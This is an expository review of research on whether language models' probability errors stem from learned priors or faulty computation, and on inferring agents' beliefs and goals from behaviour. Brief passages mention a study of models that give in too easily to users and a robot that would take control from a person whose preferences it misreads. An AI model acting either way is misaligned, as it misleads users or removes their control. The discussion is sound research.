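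Their own measurements make this doubtful. In one experiment, the models saw 100 tosses of a coin that landed heads 75% of the time for the first 50 tosses and 25% after that. Ordinary Bayesian updating for a coin with a constant bias didn't fit the models' predictions well. A rule that multiplies the weight of all earlier tosses by a discount factor γ at each step fitted much better. The table gives the discounts for five of the eight models. I = 1/(1 − γ) is the number of tosses' worth of evidence the rule retains in the long run. The last column gives the rule's prediction after a head and then a tail, starting from one imaginary head and one imaginary tail.

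| Model | Best-fitting γ | I | Probability of heads after heads, tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.91 | 11.2 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 8.4 | 0.48 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 3.2 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.47 | 1.9 | 0.36 |
| Gemma-2-2B-Instruct | 0.31 | 1.4 | 0.27 |

A Bayesian with a uniform prior over a fixed bias would estimate 0.5, and would give the same estimate if the tail had come first. The discounting rule gives more weight to recent tosses, so the order matters, and by de Finetti's theorem no prior over a fixed bias can reproduce it. Its estimates also never converge. With γ = 0.88 and a coin that lands heads 20% of the time, they keep fluctuating by about 0.1, however many tosses there are.

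The chain rule guarantees that a joint prior can still reproduce the discounting rule. That prior would look like a belief that the coin's bias drifts if γ is near 0.9, and more like a belief that tosses come in streaks if γ is near 0.3. A belief in drift isn't unreasonable here, because the coin did change halfway through. We could learn more by fitting γ to a long series of tosses from one unchanging coin. A Bayesian who suspected that the coin might change would gradually stop discounting, whereas a model with a faulty updating rule would not. So the deviations may lie in the updating or in the joint prior, but a bad prior over the coin's bias can't account for all of them.

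### Errors as effects of a prior over text

*Embers of Autoregression* (2023), the best-known explanation along these lines, traces language models' weaknesses to the problem they learned to solve, which it divides into the training task, the training data and the network's architecture. A system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text. From this perspective, the paper describes it as remarkable that language models can even imperfectly decode rot-13, a simple cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet.

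Suppose a model decodes "fgnt" as "stay" when the correct answer is "stag". A prior that favors "stay" because the word is more common can explain this mistake only if the model also allows for typing errors in the input. A correct reasoner who knew the cipher and trusted the input would ignore the prior, since "stay" would have been written "fgnl". If "stay" is 50 times as likely as "stag" in context, the model must assign a probability of at least about one in fifty to the writer having typed "t" instead of "l".

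We could check how often such slips occur in the training text. If they are much rarer there than in the network's answers, a more natural explanation is that the network decodes the letters unreliably and uses its prior over text to compensate. This resembles Zhu and colleagues' account of human probability judgments, in which a prior corrects for a small number of mental samples. The word frequencies are a learned prior, but they affect the answer only because the computation is noisy, so a model that decoded reliably could have the same prior and make no mistake.

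Applying the log-loss argument to language models also requires caution. Xie and colleagues proved in 2022 that an ideal predictor can learn from examples in a prompt by implicit Bayesian inference. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that the proof assumes training on a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are simple random processes with unobserved states, and doesn't cover arbitrary prompts in ordinary language. Later training, often with a KL penalty, may also leave the model acting on something other than its prior over text.

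### Tests on recent models

In *Variable names provide priors*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which their developers have since replaced. The models had to predict numbers in 20 scientific datasets from a few examples in the prompt. The columns had their real names in some prompts and no informative names in others.

The names helped most when examples were scarce, raising the median R² by 0.34 with five examples but by only 0.04 with 100. R² measures accuracy and is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. A prior's influence should shrink like this as examples accumulate, though the benefit would also have shrunk simply because predictions from 100 examples were already good. Attaching the names to the wrong columns removed most of the benefit, as expected if the names supplied a prior.

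A second experiment, with 25 tasks based on physical formulas, is more informative. In every example, two inputs had the same value, so the examples couldn't show which input played which role. Kinetic energy, for instance, is half the mass times the speed squared. If mass and speed are equal in every example, squaring either one fits the examples equally well. For a mass of 2 and a speed of 4, the correct formula gives 16, while swapping the roles gives 8. The models' predictions followed the inputs' names, and swapping the names reversed the predicted relation. When the researchers added examples that contradicted the names, predictions moved gradually towards the examples. Ma and colleagues judge four of the five models consistent with Bayesian updating.

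*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested updating more directly. In one task, the model had to identify an invented protein from experimental results. The researchers supplied the prior and created new proteins and experiments each time, so the model couldn't rely on remembered answers. Models that couldn't reason before answering generally violated Bayes' rule. Reasoning models calculated the posteriors exactly and stayed consistent over more than ten observations. When they could also write and run code, they closely approximated posteriors that have no exact formula.

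Fine-tuning can also teach models to make Bayesian updates. Filbry and colleagues cite *Bayesian teaching enables probabilistic reasoning in large language models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) as an example. Success with this approach shows that a network can learn to update correctly, but not that ordinary training teaches it to.

The results on reasoning also limit what a learned prior can explain. In the protein task, the prompt includes both the prior and the evidence, so a model that gets the posterior wrong could be starting from a different prior only if it disregards the one it was given. If the same model gets the answer right when it can work through the calculation, its earlier mistake looks much more like the forgetful doctor's than like the result of a belief about proteins.

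## The case that networks' errors are not priors

The chain rule guarantees that every next-token predictor has a joint prior over texts, so no list of mistakes can show that a network has no prior. But people who explain a network's mistake as a belief usually mean a belief about something other than text, such as patients or coins, and a prior of that kind may not exist. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.3 to a patient having a condition and 0.26 to the patient testing positive. In separate conversations, it assigns the condition a probability of 0.5 after a positive result and 0.1 after a negative one. The last three numbers imply that the probability of the condition before the test is 0.26 × 0.5 + 0.74 × 0.1 = 0.204, not 0.3, so no joint prior over patients and test results fits all four answers.

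Contradictions like this count against explaining an error as a prior about the subject. So do predictions that depend on the order of the data when the order carries no information, and answers that change when the model has more time to reason but no new evidence.

### Early tests on coins and weather

A Bayesian who has seen 50 tosses of a coin gives toss 51 and toss 150 the same probability of heads. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested whether language models do the same. The prompts described independent tosses of one coin and listed some results for the model to continue. The researchers generated 200 continuations for each prompt and compared the early tosses with the late ones. To see how much difference chance alone would make, they ran the same procedure on a Bayesian with a uniform prior.

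The models, all since replaced, included Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. After observing 50 tosses, most models passed when they generated 25 more, though GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. Failures were more common when the models generated 100 tosses. When open models generated ten times as many tosses as they had observed, the results drifted steadily towards one side of the coin.

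Small slips could build up this way. A model with a 1% chance of updating incorrectly at each toss has a 22% chance of doing so at least once in 25 tosses, and a 63% chance in 100. Falck and colleagues expected this and gave most weight to the short continuations. An occasional slip is a processing error that no belief about the coin explains.

Other results are harder to explain as slips. In a test with normally distributed numbers, the prompt gave their variance as 1. After 100 observations, a Bayesian's predictions should have a variance of about 1.01, because the mean is still slightly uncertain. GPT-3.5's predictions had a variance of 0.71. No prior over the mean can produce that, so a prior could explain it only by contradicting the prompt.

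GPT-3.5 was also too certain about a fair coin's bias after a few tosses and too uncertain after many. A Bayesian with a uniform prior who sees equal numbers of heads and tails has a posterior standard deviation of 0.10 after 20 tosses and 0.05 after 100. With a strong prior near one half, such as Beta(100, 100), the standard deviations are 0.034 and 0.029. A strong prior could explain GPT-3.5's early certainty, but it would also make the model more certain after many tosses, when GPT-3.5 was too uncertain.

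A model can pass the test without being Bayesian about a fixed coin. The discounting rule that Gupta and colleagues fitted to coin-toss predictions would pass exactly, because the expected change in its estimate is zero if the coming tosses follow the rule's own predictions. But the rule's estimate depends on the order of the tosses, which is irrelevant to a Bayesian who assumes a fixed coin.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, looked for contradictions between answers. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama-2 models about 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather on a random day in England. For any events A and B,

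P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0

The models' answers broke this rule and several like it, in the same pattern as people's answers. Sums with equal numbers of plus and minus terms were near zero, while sums with more plus than minus terms were positive.

The mental-sampling model predicts this pattern. With β = 1 and N = 8, it turns each probability p into 0.8p + 0.1 on average, so a sum with one extra plus term comes out at 0.1. Zhu and Griffiths prefer this explanation to one based on misread samples, though they say the answers don't clearly distinguish the two. If they are right, a prior causes the errors, but it isn't a joint prior over the weather, because a joint prior would have made every sum zero.

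### Evidence at half its weight

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested updating with likelihoods that came from the models themselves. In one of their examples, someone names a favorite author, Shakespeare or Austen, and also mentions a preference for reading social observers. The researchers measured the odds a model gave to the two names before the remark, the probability of the remark after each name, and the odds of the names after the remark. By Bayes' rule,

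log posterior odds − log prior odds = log likelihood ratio

The comparison of actual updates with those expected under Bayes' rule covered 6,460 cases. It used models that had only learned to predict text and had at most about 15 billion weights. For the models listed, the correlation between actual and expected updates was 0.48 to 0.74, but the slope of actual against expected updates was only 0.30 to 0.48, where Bayes' rule requires 1.

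This resembles the α, β rule with β below one half. Unlike in the medical test example, we can't explain the underreaction as a belief that the evidence is less reliable, because the likelihoods are the model's own. The model would need to use one likelihood ratio when predicting the remark and a weaker one when updating on it.

The slopes may exaggerate the problem, since random error in the measured likelihoods would flatten them even if the updating were correct. Imran and colleagues also suspect that the slope is related to the remarks being much less likely pieces of text than the names. The test compares texts in which the name comes first with texts in which the remark comes first. People may not write the two orders equally often, so even a perfect model of English could fail the test.

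### Predictable changes of mind

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, studied how a model's opinion changes while it reasons. They had six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, work through forecasting questions, contested opinions from an online debate forum, and decisions about whether a conference should accept a paper. A separate model read each step and scored the belief it expressed from 0 to 1. The researchers then fitted the line

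change in belief = M × earlier belief + constant

If nobody can use the earlier belief to predict the change, M is zero. A positive M means high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones.

When the models reasoned alone, M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. It averaged 0.04 for forecasts, 0.10 for contested opinions and 0.09 for papers. When M is 0.10, a model's estimates of 0.8 on one question and 0.4 on another will on average move from 0.4 apart to 0.44 apart after one more step. Instructions to think critically made almost no difference overall. But when two copies of a model debated a forecast, none of the scores differed significantly from zero.

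M depends on what actually happened over many questions, not on the model's probabilities alone, so a reasoner who updates correctly can have a positive M. Suppose a doctor is too cautious, so that 95% of the patients she gives a 0.8 probability of having the condition do have it, as do 5% of those she gives 0.2. If she then updates correctly on our 80%-accurate test, her average probability rises to 0.84 for the first group and falls to 0.16 for the second, which gives an M of 0.13.

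In forecasting, He and colleagues found that scores further from zero went with less accurate probabilities. This suggests that the models' reasoning mostly reinforced their first opinions, rather than bringing them closer to the truth as the doctor's does. The scoring model may also have rated the same opinion as firmer when it followed several paragraphs of argument. The fairly high agreement between different scorers doesn't rule this out, because they all read the same paragraphs.

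### Contradictions in current models

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven current models on the same rule that the answers about our imaginary patient broke. In one item, newspapers with different track records disagree about whether a textile plant will close. The correct probability of closure is 0.307. One newspaper, the Gazette, has a 0.258 chance of being a careful source. If it is careful, the probability of closure is 0.114, and otherwise it is 0.374. These numbers are consistent, since 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash asked for each number in a separate conversation, then compared the probability of closure a model gave directly with the probability its other answers implied.

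The table gives the gaps in log odds. Near a probability of one half, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. For some items, Potash asked each question in three wordings to distinguish persistent gaps from those that vary each time the question is asked.

| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap (95% interval) | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | 400 |
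| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) | 1,100 |

(The persistent gap is a root-mean-square over a smaller set of items, so a few large gaps can push it above the average.)

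GLM and Gemini have the same average gap for different reasons. GLM's answers mostly scatter, like the tired doctor's, so averaging several of them would reduce the gap. Gemini's answers contradict each other in much the same way however the question is worded. Only persistent gaps count against a joint prior over newspapers and plants. The evidence for such gaps is clear in three of the models and slight in GPT-6.1 Sol.

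The persistent gaps mostly differ from item to item and have little common direction, from which Potash infers that they come from each model's training and not from a shared heuristic. The mental-sampling model remains possible, however, because the gap it predicts also changes sign. With β = 1, N = 8 and two kinds of source, the direct answer should on average exceed the implied one by

0.16 × (p − c)

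where p is the underlying probability and c is the plain average of the two conditional probabilities. For the textile plant, this is one percentage point. If the recorded gaps followed this formula, a single prior over probabilities would account for them.

No such prior explains one of DeepSeek's mistakes. The item describes 300 batteries from an older and a newer production line, and the question is what fraction would keep their capacity if technicians charged all of them slowly. DeepSeek correctly put 54% of the batteries on the older line and gave the correct success rates for slow charging, 79% on the older line and 39% on the newer. These figures imply an overall success rate of 0.605. Asked directly for that rate, DeepSeek answered 0.6735, which is exactly the success rate among the batteries that technicians had actually charged slowly, most of which came from the older line. GLM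 made the same mistake about fast charging, and each model correctly answered the question that the other got wrong. Both had read the table correctly, but they answered the easier question of how often a charging method succeeded among the batteries that received it.

### What longer reasoning changes

If an error goes away when the same model spends more computation on the same prompt, it behaves like a miscalculation. The closest example so far is the protein task of Filbry and colleagues, where reasoning models did far better than the others, but this compares different models. Potash's models, which all reason, also did well on synthetic items that stated every probability, with no model's average gap above 0.055 on any group of these items. The gaps were largest on items that combined verbal descriptions ("usually", "most sources are careful") with chains of linked claims, where Haiku's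 gap averaged 0.80.

More reasoning doesn't always help, though. The two most coherent models in the table reasoned the least, and DeepSeek, which reasoned more than thirty times as much, came third. This comparison is weak evidence, because the models differ in many other ways. Comparing a model's long answers with its short ones could also mislead, since a hard question may both lengthen the reasoning and widen the gap. Potash therefore compared the three wordings of the same question. Within a question, the correlation between reasoning length and gap size ranged from −0.08 to 0.13 across models, and none was distinguishable from zero. But each model ran at a single effort setting, so the comparison covers only the variation in length at that setting, and doubling the effort might do more.

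The older results of He and colleagues also suggest that reasoning helps but does not fully solve the problem. With no special instructions, DeepSeek R1, which its developer trained to reason at length, scored 0.02 on forecasts, 0.05 on contested opinions and 0.07 on papers. DeepSeek V3, from the same developer, scored 0.03, 0.12 and 0.10.

A better experiment would first ask one model to predict its conclusions, then run it many times on the same prompts at each of several reasoning budgets. If its average answer changed with the budget in a way it hadn't predicted, that would point to a miscalculation.

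### How training can produce errors that aren't in the data

A network's architecture can push it away from Bayesian updating. A Bayesian updates one step at a time, and the effect of a new result depends on the earlier ones. A transformer's attention layers look at all the earlier tokens at once and add up a contribution from each. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, trained small transformers on sequences from a random process with three hidden states. What the attention layer computed closely matched the formula

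belief = prior + Σ (belief given one token alone − prior)

On the medical test, a positive result alone raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.308, a correction of +0.208, and a negative result alone lowers it to 0.027, a correction of −0.073. Adding both corrections to 0.1 gives 0.235 after one result of each kind, but the right answer is 0.1. After five positive results, the sum is 1.14, which is too large to be a probability.

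The trained networks corrected this in the next layer. Their final internal states had almost the same geometry as the correct Bayesian beliefs, consistent with the earlier findings of *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024). So these networks make Bayesian predictions through non-Bayesian intermediate steps. A network with too few layers to finish the correction could make systematic errors caused by its architecture rather than its training data.

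Which errors a learner makes also depends on the mix of questions in its training. *A theory of learning to infer* (Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues, 2020) tries to explain why people neglect base rates in some studies and underreact to evidence in others. It proposes that people learn a *recognition model*, which maps questions to approximate answers and adapts to the questions they usually get, instead of working out each answer from scratch. In the paper's experiment, changing the mix of questions was enough to control which of the two errors appeared.

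In a simplified version, the network is so small that it can use either the base rate or the test result, but not both. We train one copy on questions where base rates range from 1% to 99% and the tests are barely better than chance. It learns to repeat the base rate. We train another copy on questions where nearly every base rate is close to 50% and the tests vary widely in accuracy. It learns to rely on the test. We then give both copies our usual question, with a base rate of 10% and a positive result from an 80%-accurate test. The correct answer is 0.31, but the first copy answers about 0.1 and the second about 0.8.

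The second copy looks as if it had learned a prior of 0.5, even though the question states the base rate and a few of its training questions had unusual base rates. A larger network trained on the same questions would learn to use the stated base rate. We can therefore test the two explanations by enlarging the network without changing the training questions. The error should disappear if it came from limited capacity and remain if it came from a prior learned from the questions.

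### Replies in defense of priors

One reply to this evidence is that the numbers a model states don't reflect its internal beliefs. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) gives this some support. In the early rounds of games, models' internal beliefs about matters such as an opponent's strategy followed Bayes' rule much more closely than their stated beliefs did. Updating got worse as the games went on, however, so even the internal beliefs don't always follow Bayes' rule closely.

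The reply also requires us to say which quantity is the model's belief, and no candidate works for every model. Where Potash found a large gap between a model's direct answer and the answer implied by its other answers, the implied answer was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini but only 28% of the time for Haiku. Imran and colleagues used token probabilities instead of stated numbers, but they acknowledge that it is unclear whether these probabilities guide what a model does.

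For some purposes, it doesn't matter what the model really believes. *BASIL* (2025), which studies models that give in too easily to their users, checks only whether the probabilities a model states obey Bayes' rule. If a model's stated probabilities contradict each other, they can mislead someone who uses them to choose a treatment, even if its underlying beliefs are consistent.

Another reply is that each prompt is itself evidence, as our explanation might have been for the doctor who forgot the base rate. Some experiments don't rule this out. When asking about the Gazette, Potash told the models to suppose that a completely reliable check had shown it to be careful. A model might treat the fact that someone had checked the Gazette as further evidence about it, and Potash didn't try a different framing.

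Falck and colleagues tried to rule out such inferences by feeding each toss GPT-4 generated back to it as part of the user's message. GPT-4's interface labels text as coming from the user or the model, so GPT-4 could otherwise have treated its own tosses differently from the real ones.

The reply is least convincing when only the wording changes. Potash's three versions began with "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". The resulting gaps varied with a standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.64 log odds, depending on the model. To explain this variation by priors, one would have to hold that the phrase "how likely" is evidence about a textile plant. Some of the variation was probably randomness between runs, since Potash asked each version only once, but a fixed prior can't explain that either.

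Defenders can also point out that larger models tend to be more coherent. Zhu and Griffiths found smaller violations in the larger model of each pair, and Imran and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between their measure of coherence and the logarithm of the number of weights. In Potash's tests, the direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were within two percentage points of the implied ones on average, while Haiku, a smaller model from the same developer as Opus, had a gap three times as large as Opus's when measured in log odds. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generally did worst in the tests by Falck and colleagues, who suspect that training these models to follow instructions was the cause.

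But improvement with size is better evidence for computation errors than for priors. By the log-loss argument, networks trained on the same texts should end up with the same prior, so if only the smaller one makes a mistake, its limits are the more likely cause. In the Pythia models, which were all trained on the same collection of texts, the correlation between expected and actual updates rose from 0.51 in the version with 0.2 billion weights to 0.68 in the version with 12 billion. The slope of actual against expected updates rose only from 0.34 to 0.40, so a sixtyfold increase in size removed less than a tenth of the underreaction to evidence.

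## Inferring an agent's beliefs and goals from its mistakes

Most of the tests so far ask an agent for probabilities. A mistake is harder to explain when we see only what the agent does, because a false belief, an unusual goal and a slip in reasoning can all lead to the same bad choice. A doctor might send home patients who need treatment. Better statistics will help if she has the base rate wrong, and rechecking her arithmetic will help if she miscalculated, but neither will help if she thinks a needless treatment is far worse than a missed case.

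### One refusal, three explanations

Suppose an agent can take a sure 1 or a gamble that pays 4 half the time and nothing otherwise. The gamble is worth 2 on average, but the agent takes the sure 1. At least three kinds of agent would do this:

- A *doubtful* agent thinks the gamble succeeds only one time in eight, so it expects 4/8 = 0.5. Any probability below 1/4 would have the same effect.
- A *risk-averse* agent knows the odds but values an amount of money at its cube root. The prize of 4 is worth 1.59 to it, which makes the gamble worth 0.79.
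- A *careless* agent knows the odds and cares only about the average payoff, but forgets to multiply by the prize. It compares 1 with 0.5.

We can tell them apart by changing the situation:

| Change | Doubtful | Risk-averse | Careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent watches 100 plays, and 50 succeed | Gambles | Takes the sure 1 | Takes the sure 1 |
| The gamble pays 4 for failure instead of success | Gambles | Takes the sure 1 | Takes the sure 1 |
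| The prize rises to 100 | Gambles | Gambles | Takes the sure 1 |
| The agent gets ten more minutes but no new facts | Takes the sure 1 | Takes the sure 1 | May gamble |

If the doubtful agent's belief is as firm as if it had seen one success in eight plays, the 100 new plays raise its estimated probability of success to 51/108, or 0.47, and it then expects 1.89 from the gamble. If failure pays instead of success, the agent expects 4 × 7/8 = 3.5 before those plays.

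Raising the prize identifies the careless agent but doesn't distinguish the other two. The doubtful agent gambles when the prize is more than eight times the sure amount, and so does the risk-averse agent, since half the cube root of 8 is 1. They make the same choices whatever the two amounts are, but their choices can differ if we also let them bet on failure.

More than one of these explanations may also apply to a real agent. For example, an agent that is only mildly pessimistic (it thinks success is 40% likely) and moderately risk-averse (it values money at its square root) will refuse, because 0.4 × 2 is less than 1.

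The table also depends on the assumptions that watching the gamble changes what the agent believes but not what it wants, that extra time reduces its errors without changing its tastes, and that it doesn't suspect us of rigging the bets. An agent that thinks people only offer it rigged bets would refuse to bet on either success or failure, just like the risk-averse agent.

### Why behavior can't settle the question alone

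*Inverse reinforcement learning* methods infer an agent's goals from its behavior, and they usually assume that the agent acts optimally apart from random noise. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what we can infer if we don't know how rational the agent is.

One model of an agent has two parts. The *reward function* R specifies how much the agent values each action in each state. The *planner* p turns a reward function into a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state, and contains all the agent's biases and errors. An observer knows the whole policy π, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise, and looks for a planner and a reward function such that p(R) = π.

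Any reward function R can be part of such a pair, because we can choose a planner that ignores its input and always produces π. The complete class theorem fixes the agent's losses and lets only the prior vary, whereas here the goals can vary too. Armstrong and Mindermann add that whatever an observer does to serve the agent's unknown goal, there is some reward function for which the loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

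One might hope to exclude silly explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and they show that three *degenerate* pairs are about as simple as any pair can be:

- The agent wants nothing, and its planner produces π whatever the reward.
- The agent is perfectly rational, and its only goal is to do exactly what it does. The reward is 1 for the action that π prescribes and 0 for any other.
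- The agent is perfectly anti-rational. It hates exactly what it does, and always picks the action it hates most.

The proof compares the complexity of each pair with that of the policy π. A short program can produce π from any pair by applying the planner to the reward function, so no pair can be much simpler than π. A few lines of code can also build each degenerate pair from π, so none of the degenerate pairs is much more complex than π.

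We also can't use simplicity to tell a goal from its opposite. Suppose a planner p and a reward function R give a sensible account of the risk-averse agent. The agent would behave the same way if it wanted the reverse of R and its planner pursued the reverse of whatever it wanted. This second account is almost as simple as the first, since it adds only two minus signs.

These results assume a programming language in which such operations are short. Inventing a language in which the sensible account is a single character would build the answer into the language. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that sensible accounts are considerably more complex than degenerate ones, because they must include details such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate or wine. Even if this conjecture is false, we still can't use simplicity to choose between R and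 its opposite.

### Replies to the impossibility result

Even so, people judge each other's goals and errors every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation, which the paper calls *normative assumptions*. Our table worked because we used several of these assumptions. The anti-rational agent also fits every cell of the table, and we excluded it only because we don't think agents are like that.

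Another suggestion is to use a different measure of simplicity. Counting running time as well as program length doesn't help, because the agent that wants nothing takes no longer to simulate than π. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be similarly complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but a combination that uses one of these pairs in some states and another in the rest could still meet the requirement.

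We could also suppose that people's biases were the best use of limited computation in the environments where humans evolved. This would restrict the planner, but Armstrong and Mindermann think it would be extremely difficult in practice. The approach also assumes that people roughly aim to maximize their reproductive fitness, which they don't.

A more promising reply is to look inside the agent. In the paper's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting as if his is stronger, and she decides to call. She might want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she might want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his confidence that she will. These goals are opposites, but either could lead her to call. If we could read Alice's algorithm and saw that it estimates her chances of winning from the cards and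 calls when they are above one half, we would conclude that she wants the money.

Using an agent's algorithm to identify its goal works only if we know what the parts of the algorithm represent. In a program, a variable called "cards" probably represents cards. A neural network's weights have no such labels, so we would have to work out what they represent first.

The result also does little harm to prediction, because all the pairs that fit the full policy predict the same actions. The choice between them matters to someone who wants to help the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a robot that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from that person, which is alarming if the robot has mistaken an unusual preference for an error.

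### Assuming rational action on false beliefs

One useful normative assumption is that the agent plans well by its own lights, so that its systematic mistakes come from false beliefs. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, used it to infer what people believe about how their actions affect the world. The method requires the observer to know the agent's goals on some training tasks. It then assumes that

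probability of action a in state s ∝ exp(Q(s, a))

where Q(s, a) is the reward the agent expects from taking a and acting similarly afterwards. (The exact formula also includes a bonus for keeping options open.) The agent calculates Q with its own model of the world, which may be wrong, and the algorithm searches for the model that makes the observed actions most probable.

We can try this on the gamble. If the agent thinks success has probability p and values money at face value, Q is 1 for the sure thing and 4p for the gamble. The agent refuses with probability

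1 / (1 + exp(4p − 1))

This is highest when p = 0, so after one refusal the best-fitting belief is that the gamble never pays. Reddy and colleagues describe the same problem. With only one task, we can explain any action by supposing the agent thinks it leads straight to the goal. They therefore use several tasks with different goals and assume the agent has the same model in all of them. They sometimes also require the model to predict only outcomes that some action could really produce.

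They tested the method on simulated users whose false beliefs they knew. In one test, users moved around a grid of 49 squares towards various targets but were wrong about what the buttons did. For example, pressing "left" might move them down. The algorithm recovered these beliefs more accurately as it saw more tasks, and it learned them much more easily when the buttons were scrambled in the same way on every square. In another test, the user steered an object in the false belief that it had no inertia, and the algorithm correctly inferred this belief.

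A model of someone's false beliefs can also help us find out what they want. Reddy and colleagues showed that a standard method learned the wrong goals from users whose buttons were scrambled, because it assumed they knew what the buttons did. It learned accurate goals once it used the inferred beliefs. Inferring beliefs and goals together worked much worse, though still better than chance. They connect this to Armstrong and Mindermann's result.

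Twelve people then played a game in which they had to land a spacecraft. They often crashed, as if they underestimated gravity, and the model that best fit their play was a slower version of the game. The researchers used this model to infer where a player was trying to go, then had the computer choose an action that would take the craft there in the actual game. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the craft carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

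The study shows that the model was useful, but not that the players held the beliefs it attributed to them. Players who understood the physics but reacted too slowly might also have flown as if the game were slower. Reddy and colleagues similarly acknowledge that people who know the real dynamics may plan with a simplified version because they lack the computational resources to do better. We could test whether slow reactions explain the errors by letting players pause between moves. Slow players should improve, while players with a false belief about gravity should keep misjudging it.

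If the assumption of good planning is wrong, the algorithm still returns a belief. Suppose the careless agent refuses to bet 1 on success and then refuses to bet 1 on failure. By symmetry, the best-fitting p is now 1/2. This happens to be what the agent believes, but under the fitted model it would refuse both bets only 7% of the time. If it keeps refusing, we should conclude from the poor fit that the model is wrong. We would miss this if we looked only at the estimate.

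*Inverse rational control* extends the approach to agents that can't see everything relevant to their choices. Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019) propose it for animals in neuroscience experiments in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*. They suppose that an animal may do badly at the experimenter's task because it is solving a different task, choosing the actions with the highest expected value under its own model of the world. The method looks for the model that makes the animal's actions most likely, given what it sensed.

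The assumption here covers updating as well as planning. Like the agent with β = 1/2 on the medical test, an animal that gives evidence half its proper weight will treat a sensor that is right 80% of the time as if it were right 66.7% of the time. Fitting that belief is enough to predict what the animal will do with the same sensor. But the animal will treat a sensor that is right 90% of the time as if it were right 75% of the time, and we could predict this only if we had identified the error in its updating.

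### How far correct beliefs determine behavior

An agent can be right about everything it has experienced and still be hard to predict somewhere new. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, derive limits on what an observer can infer about such an agent. They assume that an AI system has an internal causal model and chooses the decision with the highest expected utility under it. They also assume that the AI is *grounded*, meaning that it correctly predicts the effects of each decision in its training environment. The observer sees these effects, including their utility, but not the AI's internal model.

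In their main example, an AI chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Blood pressure also affects the outcome, and 40% of patients in the training environment have it at a certain level. We now want to use the AI on patients who take a second drug that puts everyone's blood pressure at that level. The observer knows how patients who were already at the level respond, but not what the AI believes about the other 60%:

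| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Already at the level, good outcome | 20% | 40% |
| Already at the level, bad outcome | 20% | 0% |
| Not at the level before, outcome unknown | 60% | 60% |
| Possible success rate with the second drug | 20% to 80% | 40% to 100% |

The AI might believe that treatment 1 is better by as much as 0.8 or worse by as much as 0.4. Bellot and colleagues construct two models that agree on all the training data but recommend different treatments once everyone takes the second drug. Watching the AI in training for longer would not tell us which model it has.

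When the new situation is more familiar, the observer can sometimes exclude a decision. Let q be the share of patients already at the level, and let a and b be the success rates of the better and worse treatments among them. In this example, the paper's general condition for ruling out the worse treatment becomes

q(a − b) > 1 − q

The left side is the known advantage of the better treatment, and the right side is the largest disadvantage it could have from the unfamiliar patients. If q is 0.9, a difference in success rates of more than 0.11 is enough, but no difference is enough if q is one half or less.

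Errors make the condition harder to meet. Suppose the agent reliably rejects a decision only when it thinks another is better by more than λ. We then add λ to the right side of the condition, so with q = 0.9 and λ = 0.1, the required difference doubles to 0.22.

Bellot and colleagues also relax the other assumptions. The first column of numbers is the lowest possible value of the AI's preference for treatment 1 over treatment 0, and the second is the same bound for the reverse preference. We could rule out a treatment only if one of these numbers were positive. A value of −1 would mean that the observer had learned nothing.

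| Assumption | Treatment 1 over 0 | Treatment 0 over 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is grounded and pursues the measured outcome | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| Its beliefs about the training environment may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| It pursues a proxy that is good at least 90% of the time when the measured outcome is good | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| The AI knows that blood pressure will change, but nobody specifies how | −1 | −1 |

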